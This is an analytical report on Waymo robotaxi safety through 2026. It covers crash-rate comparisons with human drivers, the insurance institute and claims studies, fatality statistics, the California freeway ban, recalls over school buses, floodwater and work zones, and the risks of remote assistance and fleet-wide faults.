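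The comparison also depends on location. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) describes a company study which found that drivers on the surface streets of Memphis have fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. Waymo takes its human benchmark from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives the most weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

The benchmark does not account for the time of day. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are two to six times the average, and the share of driving done overnight is about four times as large for Waymo's cars as for people. A second company study, which matched the human rates by hour as well as by place, found that Waymo had 359 fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles than human drivers would have had, or 2.8 fewer per million miles. The figure in the main comparison is 3.1 fewer, so matching by hour seems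 to make little difference overall, although the two comparisons cover different periods.

A growing fleet can have more crashes even if it drives more safely. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, while its crash rate per mile fell.

### Waymo's results through June 2026

Waymo's latest figures, published on September 24, 2026, cover 271.3 million rider-only miles in five areas. They include every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

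| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

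The serious-injury result is based on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had three, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Because of chance, a count of three could plausibly occur when the expected count is between about 0.6 and 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent. The count may also be slightly too low, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only once it has the police report.

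Waymo keeps changing its software, so an average over all years could hide a recent decline in safety. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives totals through March. Subtracting them from the June figures leaves roughly 20 to 35 injury crashes in 50.7 million miles for the latest quarter, or about 0.5 per million miles, which looks no worse than the average.

### Which crashes the cars avoid

The method and the 11 crash types come from a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The table shows the latest counts of injury crashes for the main types.

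| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

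Fewer crashes at intersections account for almost half of the total reduction. Front-to-rear crashes fell least among these types, and they make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes. A car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead by leaving more room and monitoring the road, but it has little control over whether the driver behind hits it.

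Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, finds that in the more severe rear-end crashes involving driverless cars from all American operators, the driverless car hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it. Among human drivers the ratio is one to one, because every two-car rear-end crash has one car that hits and one that gets hit. Jang warns that abrupt braking could distort such a ratio, because a car that brakes hard is more likely to be hit from behind, but the data did not show this happening.

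Waymo's cars set this record while keeping long gaps behind the vehicle ahead, at least in the older recordings. The record is therefore weak evidence about how safe the same cars would be if they followed only a few metres behind.

The results differ by city, mainly because human drivers do:

| Area | Waymo's miles | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
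| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies by a factor of less than two, while the human benchmark varies by a factor of more than three. The large reduction in San Francisco therefore depends heavily on whether Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is accurate.

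### The insurance institute's study

In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked Waymo's safety with a different method. They started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. That left 736 usable reports across all companies.

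The researchers read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was usually not enough.

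They did not count a crash solely because a car had to be towed, because a light knock can disable a sensor and strand a robotaxi that a person could have driven home. In Jang's larger collection of reports, only the automated vehicle needed a tow in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle did in just 159.

Of the 736 crashes, Teoh and colleagues counted the 80 they judged reportable and the 79 they judged possibly reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these 159 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06, which comes from police records in the same metropolitan areas, excluding freeways. For crashes with injuries, Waymo's rate was 81 percent lower.

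| Area | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

The Austin figure is very uncertain because it comes from only two crashes in 555,000 miles. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, with 84 percent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers.

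San Francisco is more puzzling, because Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes there. Part of the explanation is that Waymo was driving mostly in the dense city itself, while the institute's human figure also covers Oakland and other surrounding places. Police in the region also seem to record fewer minor crashes. More than half of the human drivers' crashes in the San Francisco data involved an injury, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix.

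For injury crashes alone, the institute's San Francisco figures show a 76 percent reduction. A harsher test compares Waymo's current rate of 0.67 with the institute's human rate of 1.27, raised to 1.87 to allow for unreported crashes. Waymo's claim of 90 percent may be too high for the region as a whole, but its rate is still 64 percent lower on this test.

The institute's method is weakest in its reliance on narratives that the companies wrote. Jang had a language model classify the same kind of report and found 512 crashes in which a data field named a police agency. In 237 of them, the narrative never mentioned the police and the model judged the crash too minor to report. Human readers may have made the same mistake.

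In the institute's own check, police were involved in 68 percent of the crashes its researchers judged reportable, 42 percent of the doubtful ones and 16 percent of those they rejected. Applying these shares to all of Waymo's driverless crashes gives an estimated total of about 83 with police involvement, or 1.7 per million miles, which would be 59 percent below the human rate instead of 68 percent.

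### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports, because people file them to get compensation. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers from the same postcodes. Over the first 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 percent fewer property damage claims than the human drivers, and no injury claims.

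A later study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88 percent fewer property claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so vehicle age explains little of Waymo's advantage.

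Liability claims also show who was at fault better than crash counts do, since someone who runs into a stopped robotaxi has a poor case against its owner. But claims can take years to settle, and people may treat a large company differently from a private driver.

### Objections to the comparison

Neither Waymo's comparison nor the institute's includes freeways, where 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the study areas took place. Both studies excluded freeways for both driverless cars and human drivers, so the comparison is still fair for city streets. But it cannot show that driverless cars are safe at freeway speeds, and Waymo's withdrawal from freeways in November 2026 will delay the evidence. The safety benefit may also be smaller on freeways because, according to Awan, human drivers' rate of fatal crashes is 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways.

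A robotaxi with nobody inside has no occupants to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the institute's study, 31 involved an empty car, and 81 percent of those caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent of the crashes in which the car was occupied.

Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seats. Airbag crashes and injury crashes both fell by 82 percent, which is good evidence that empty seats are not the main reason for the drop in injuries.

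Empty cars explain part of the difference in injury rates. In Jang's sample of more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28 percent of crashes involving driverless cars, 44 percent of those in which the driverless car had passengers, and 66 percent of those involving human-driven cars. If Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion as the increase from 28 to 44 percent, it would be about 1.04 per million miles, still 72 percent below the benchmark.

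Driving without passengers also adds miles on which a robotaxi can crash. In California last summer, robotaxis had passengers on board for 52 percent of their distance, so they drove 1.92 miles for each mile with a passenger. At that rate, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles become 1.29 per million miles with a passenger. This is 66 percent lower than the 3.77 for a private car that never drove empty.

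If Waymo's cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, they would have to drive about 5.6 times as far as the drivers they replaced to cause as many injury crashes. Waymo therefore understates its case when it says total driving would have to grow by more than 80 percent before its cars caused a net increase in crashes.

Waymo supplies both the crash reports and the mileage, and the institute used the company's mileage too. But the law requires companies to report crashes, and the regulator can act against those that leave something out. It acted against Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, for failing to report fully on a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Waymo also publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculation.

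Nobody checks the mileage in the same way, but a modest error would not change the conclusion. A company with an ordinary injury rate would have to claim more than five times the distance it drove to match Waymo's reported rate.

The human drivers used as the benchmark include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar*, Fitzgerald (2026) cites an estimate that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of transit riders, and argues that investing in transit would save more lives.

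The average driver is the right benchmark for predicting what happens when robotaxis replace today's traffic, but it is less useful for deciding how safe the technology should be. Of the 359 injury crashes that Waymo avoided in the hour-by-hour study, 53 percent would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., so much of its advantage comes from hours when more drivers are impaired. Nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so a separate benchmark for them is hard to calculate. To match Waymo, they would need to have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the average driver.

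### Why deaths are harder to compare

More than 36,000 people die on American roads each year, according to an official quoted by Smart Cities Dive. Over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, that is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate since 2014 between 1.1 and 1.4. A fleet of human-driven cars could therefore travel tens of millions of miles without a death.

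Suppose that deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile. The chance of none in n miles is

e^(−rn)

If a fleet averages r deaths per mile, the probability that it drives n miles without a death is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. A fleet that has driven n miles without a death therefore has a true rate below about 3/n deaths per mile, with 95 percent confidence. To show at that confidence level that its rate is below 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death.

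Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published this calculation in *Driving to Safety* in 2016. Using the death rate at the time, they got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. Waymo's fleet now covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, but at that pace it would still need more than 40 years to cover 8.8 billion.

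The national rate is also the wrong benchmark for a robotaxi because it includes freeways and rural roads and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved. On the streets in the institute's study, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, an average of 1.1 vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over the 50 million miles that Waymo drove in the study. Waymo had none, but average human drivers would also have had none over that distance about a third of the time.

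Waymo's driverless cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of cars waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, rear-ended a Waymo, and another driver then hit the motorcyclist and fled. Public accounts suggest that human error, not the robotaxi, caused both crashes. The best-known earlier death, of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Tempe in 2018, does not count as a driverless crash because a safety driver was at the wheel.

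A fair count must include crashes that were the other driver's fault, since the human figure includes them. If those two were Waymo's only fatal crashes through June 2026, its cars had two where human drivers would have had about six over the same distance. With two crashes, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is 6.3/n instead of 3/n, or 2.3 per 100 million miles. That is just above the human rate of 2.2, so the record, though it looks good, does not yet prove that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes.

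For this reason, Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of deaths. It cites the fall in serious injuries and a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Simulations of this kind can show that the software would not have repeated people's mistakes, but not whether it would make new ones.

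### Tesla, Zoox, Baidu and the rest

The other companies publish little or no driverless mileage, so no comparable rates exist for them. The institute found ten crashes involving Zoox that were at least possibly reportable, including those with a safety driver. That would be a good record over 10 million miles, but more than twice the human rate over one million.

Cruise had 50 such crashes, 41 of them in driverless operation, before it took its cars off the road in late 2023. The researchers thought Cruise's driverless cars were, or might have been, the main cause of 22 percent of their crashes, compared with 16 percent for Waymo. The difference is small and based on few crashes, and these percentages don't measure how often either company's cars crashed.

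Tesla's driver-assistance systems account for most of the federal crash reports about Level 2 cars, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this more to the number of Teslas on the road than to a higher risk per mile. Because a person has to supervise these systems, their record reflects the car and driver together and cannot be used to judge the safety of Tesla's driverless cars.

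Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide do most of their driving in China, where the American crash-reporting order does not apply. Even with complete crash counts from China, a comparison with human drivers would require the distance the companies' cars drove there and the crash rate of human drivers in China.

Jang's method compares the kinds of crashes a company's cars have, so it does not need mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, as do crashes in which one car turns across another's path. When Jang left out the largest operator, the remaining driverless cars still rear-ended other vehicles far less often than other vehicles rear-ended them. But a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every kind would have the same mix, so this comparison cannot establish that any of these companies' cars are safer than a human driver.

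Teoh and colleagues want all companies to report their mileage by month and place, separating driverless from supervised driving. They also want the federal data to list each crash only once and to use the same injury scale as the police. Waymo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it supports a common reporting standard (*Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record*). Until regulators require one, the evidence that driverless cars are safer than human drivers applies only to Waymo, on the streets where it has chosen to drive.

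## Situations that still defeat driverless cars

To replace human drivers completely, self-driving cars would have to handle every road, whereas Waymo chooses the streets its cars use. They would also have to drive in all the weather that people drive in, cope when nobody is available to advise them, and reach a safe place by themselves if a sensor or computer failed.

Today's services avoid many of these situations. Waymo's cars carry passengers only in certain cities and, for now, only on surface streets. They stay off some roads when floods are likely, and they can request help from remote staff in ambiguous situations. A taxi company can work within these limits because it can refuse trips its cars can't make, but someone whose only car is driverless needs it to make every trip. Some of the capacity gains, such as those from intersections without traffic lights, also require almost every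 car to be automated.

Regulators can also shrink an operating domain. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger domain for Waymo on November 21, 2025, according to a company filing. Less than a year later, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

### The freeway ban

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, after years of driving on them without passengers. Freeway routes cut some journey times around San Francisco by up to half, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*.

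In Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones, once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo had to file with NHTSA, describes both sets of incidents. One passenger said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026). He also said it swerved around trucks and sped away from police before a remote operator reportedly intervened, according to Miami Herald's *Waymo Freeway Robotaxis Paused After Rider Says Trip Turned Terrifying*.

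Waymo stopped freeway driving and updated its software in the second half of June. The new version was supposed to recognise work zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the cars near them. The cars began returning to freeways on June 25. Passenger trips resumed gradually from late July, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

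Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered an active work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass police who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, a patrol car with flashing lights zigzags slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, usually so workers can clear the road ahead. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past. An officer swerved in front to slow it down, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

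Waymo changed its software on November 6 to keep its cars away from closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to the recall filing cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

On November 11, the California DMV barred driverless Waymos from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where workers and equipment were present. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) notes that the order covers both the company's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit. When the order became public on November 17, Waymo said it had also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It still tests on freeways with a specialist on board, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

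Waymo replied that the work-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and that it was working with the state to resume. The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can reliably handle work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but has given no date. At the end of November, Rivers reported that the company still had no final repair.

### Why freeways are hard without a driver

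Developers long expected freeways to be the easy part, because they have no jaywalkers or left turns across oncoming traffic. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) cites the journalist Andrew Hawkins, who wrote in The Verge that Waymo had reversed that expectation. Driving on freeways is much harder without human supervision. Google's project could already drive on them by 2013 with an employee supervising, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

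Confusing situations are harder for a driverless car to handle at high speed. On a city street, the car can often stop and ask a remote worker for help. At 65 mph (29 m/s), it travels 290 metres in the ten seconds the worker might take to look at the camera images and answer. If it stops in its lane to wait, it becomes a hazard.

At higher speeds, the car also has to interpret the scene from further away. With a half-second response and braking at 6 m/s², it needs about 85 metres to stop from 65 mph but only 16 metres from 25 mph. A row of cones looks small from 85 metres, but the car already has to identify which lane the cones close.

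In its filing about the spring incidents, Waymo attributes them partly to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A car that has to merge into fast, dense traffic looks for free space, and a lane closed for construction has plenty, but a human driver understands why that lane is empty.

### Faults that returned after a repair

Five of Waymo's recalls cover situations that its cars repeatedly mishandled. In these recalls, Waymo usually updates the software or adds a limit on where the cars may go, so the cars stay in service.

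| Recall filed | Cars | Fault | Repair | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off while a school bus was still stopped with its lights flashing | Software update | More violations, and a new federal inquiry |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for deep water on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drive | Cars stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco |
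| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway work zones | Software update and more remote help | Eleven more incidents in closed lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving for now | Final repair still in development |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update | Too early to tell |

**School buses.** American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. Waymo's cars stopped, but some then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the error to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 and changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software has a feature that keeps cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software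 treated some cars waiting for a school bus as if they were blocking it, and moved them out of its way.

The feature had not caused this behaviour until the new prediction method exposed the conflict. Police issued 12 citations in about seven weeks. Waymo rolled out a correction between November 5 and 17, but BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district counted at least five violations afterwards. School officials quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* said that in one case a Waymo drove on while a student who had crossed in front of it was still in the road.

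**Floodwater.** On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep and drove on at reduced speed. A driverless car must judge the depth of water as well as detect it, because a car that stopped for every puddle would be useless in rain. The water hides the road, so a shallow puddle can look much like a flood, and the car has to rely on clues such as where the water meets the kerb or how other vehicles are getting through.

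Waymo responded by keeping cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high, which works only if the company knows where the water will be. NHTSA told Waymo to amend its report because the report did not describe a final repair. In November 2026, Waymo paused service in San Francisco after cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to an Engadget headline linked in *Waymo Doesn't Do Freeways, Can't Drive In The Rain* (Binkowski, 2026).

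**Work zones.** Waymo's cars compare what they see with a detailed map, but the map is wrong in a work zone. The car has to work out the temporary layout from cones, signs and painted lines that may conflict. A wide gap between two cones could be the way through or an opening left for trucks. Knutsson writes in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* that these layouts can also change quickly. Part of Waymo's June repair was to identify planned work zones in advance, which doesn't help with unplanned lane closures.

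**Police and emergency crews.** One of the November recalls followed a collision in which a Waymo was obeying an officer directing traffic when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver remembers that the officer is there and that the last signal was to stop. The software has to keep following that instruction, detect when it no longer applies, and determine whether a gesture is meant for its own car or the one alongside.

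Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. People can easily mislead a car that obeys anyone, but a car that requires proof may block a fire engine. Hogan argues more broadly that driving is a social activity as well as a set of rules. The traffic break on Interstate 280 supports this argument, because no sign or road marking tells drivers to stay behind a swerving patrol car.

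### Why rare situations are hard to train and test for

Driving software learns largely from examples, and it has few examples of unusual events. Before opening freeway trips, Waymo tried to make up for this by testing on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation, and by varying recorded situations to create new ones. Engineers can simulate a traffic break thousands of times, but only after somebody has thought of it. In new cities, the cars encounter local customs that developers may not have considered. According to The Star, the cars have no script for some of what they encounter.

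Testing a repair is slow for the same reason. Waymo's eight closed-lane incidents in the autumn came over 37 days, or about one every four and a half days. If they had occurred at random, a useless repair would still have been followed by three days without an incident about half the time. On the same assumption, Waymo would have needed two weeks without an incident to be 95 percent confident that the repair had made a difference. It would have needed longer than that because the incidents came in clusters, with three cars entering the same work zone on November 5.

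As the school bus case shows, a change that improves one behaviour can damage another that already worked, so engineers have to repeat their old tests after every update. They can automate much of this testing, but the tests can't cover combinations nobody has foreseen.

### What remote staff can do

When a Waymo's software can't determine with confidence how to proceed, it can request help from a remote worker, who views the car's camera feeds. The worker might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a path around an obstruction. The software remains in control and can reject the suggestion. Remote workers do not steer the car, and a quarter-second delay would make doing so dangerous at speed. If the car still can't move, someone has to retrieve it in person.

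Waymo told a US senator in early 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. If all the cars were in service, the average car could have had a worker's full attention at most 2.3 percent of the time. Cruise said in 2023 that its cars needed help 2 to 4 percent of the time. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that driverless cars are "highly automated" rather than autonomous, because of all the people working behind the scenes.

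Remote staff who assist the cars can also make mistakes. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

### When many cars need help at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars stopped at intersections across the city and blocked traffic. The company suspended its service until the next day.

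A dark traffic signal is hard for a driverless car. The car has to distinguish a signal that is off from one hidden by glare or a truck. If the signal is off, drivers must treat the intersection as an all-way stop, and people often settle whose turn it is with a glance or a wave.

Waymo said its cars were designed to follow this rule and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that staff replied late. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross with fewer requests.

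A power failure can quickly overwhelm such a system. Suppose 70 workers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 8,400 an hour. On a normal day, 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, which takes up little more than a third of the workers' time. Then the power fails in a city with 800 of the cars. Each moving car there reaches a dark signal every two minutes and asks for help. After answering requests from other cities, the workers can handle about 6,200 an hour from this one, enough to keep only about 210 cars moving. The other 590 wait at intersections for almost six minutes at a time. In a lane that normally carries 800 cars an hour, close to 80 vehicles would collect behind each stopped car before it moved.

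If the cars sent requests at fewer than about a quarter of the dark signals, the same staff would have almost no backlog. Waymo's remedy could therefore work well for power cuts. An earthquake that also disrupted the mobile phone network would be worse, because the cars' requests might not get through.

### One fault in every car

Human drivers make far more mistakes than Waymo's cars do, but they mostly don't make the same mistake at the same moment. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of stalling on a given day. If the stalls are independent, about one car stalls a day, and the chance of ten or more stalling on the same day is roughly one in ten million. If a shared fault causes the stalls, no cars stall on 999 days out of 1,000, and all of them stall on the remaining day. The average is one stall a day in both cases, but a fleet that stalls all at once could block a whole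 district.

A single software release spread the school bus fault to a fleet of 3,067 cars, whereas a human driver who misunderstands the school bus rule endangers the children on one route. However, one good update can also correct the whole fleet within days, which is impossible with millions of human drivers.

Cars that run the same software can get in one another's way even when none of them is faulty, because they respond to the same information in the same way. In 2025, a prankster in San Francisco got about 50 people to order Waymos to the same dead-end street, and the cars came.

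The danger to traffic grows with the share of cars that are automated. The cars that stalled in December 2025 were a tiny part of the city's traffic, and human drivers could usually get around them. If half the cars on a street ran the same software and stopped together, other drivers would have no way around. Closely spaced platoons would leave even less room. A city could reduce the risk by licensing several companies with different software, although their cars might still depend on the same phone network.

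### Whether to expand before every fault is fixed

Waymo bases its case for expanding on its crash record. It reports that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The fleet covers about 4 million miles a week, roughly half of them with passengers. If those rides replaced private car trips, Waymo's figures imply about five fewer injury crashes a week, even counting the miles its cars drive empty. Delaying a doubling of the fleet by a year would then result in about 270 more injury crashes. On this view, holding the cars back until they make no strange mistakes subjects them to a standard that no human driver meets, and more people are injured in the meantime.

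A yearly survey of American school bus drivers suggests that human drivers also pass stopped buses illegally, around 40 million times a school year, or about once every 80,000 miles. Waymo's fleet probably drove more than 15 million miles in the period when it received its 12 citations. Citations undercount Waymo's violations, because police cite only a fraction of them, but the comparison still makes it doubtful that its cars were worse than people. Waymo's safety board also looked at human violation rates before deciding on the recall.

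Reimer told Sataua that human drivers are a reasonable starting point, but that a company that wants to expand has to be "magnitudes safer". He also warns that miles driven with older software may be weak evidence of how safe the current version is, though the latest quarter's injury rate looked no worse than the average.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, sees a conflict between possible statistical gains in safety and specific unsafe behaviour, such as endangering schoolchildren. He considers Waymo's claims overstated and expects it will take years to learn how safe robotaxis are at scale. Until then, he thinks people will judge them incident by incident.

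In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a parked car near a primary school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph. That may be true, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly past a school at drop-off time. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

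The two sides disagree less about freeways than it seems. Waymo's crash comparison excludes freeways, and the absence of collisions in closed lanes is weak evidence of safety, because eleven incidents without a collision are statistically compatible with a risk as high as 24 percent per incident. The people in danger are workers on foot who never agreed to take part. The case for fixing this fault first is therefore stronger than for a fault such as stalling at a dark traffic signal, where the main harm is delay and removing the cars could lead to more crashes.

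California's order roughly follows this distinction, since it stops driverless freeway travel but lets the rest of the service continue. Police in the state used to have no way to ticket a driverless car, because there was no driver to cite. Since July 2026, they have been able to issue a notice to the company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law.

NHTSA mostly acts after something has gone wrong. It opened its first school bus investigation in 2025 after a media report about a single car. Waymo then chose its own repair and told the agency about it. In November 2026, the agency began to examine whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the update.
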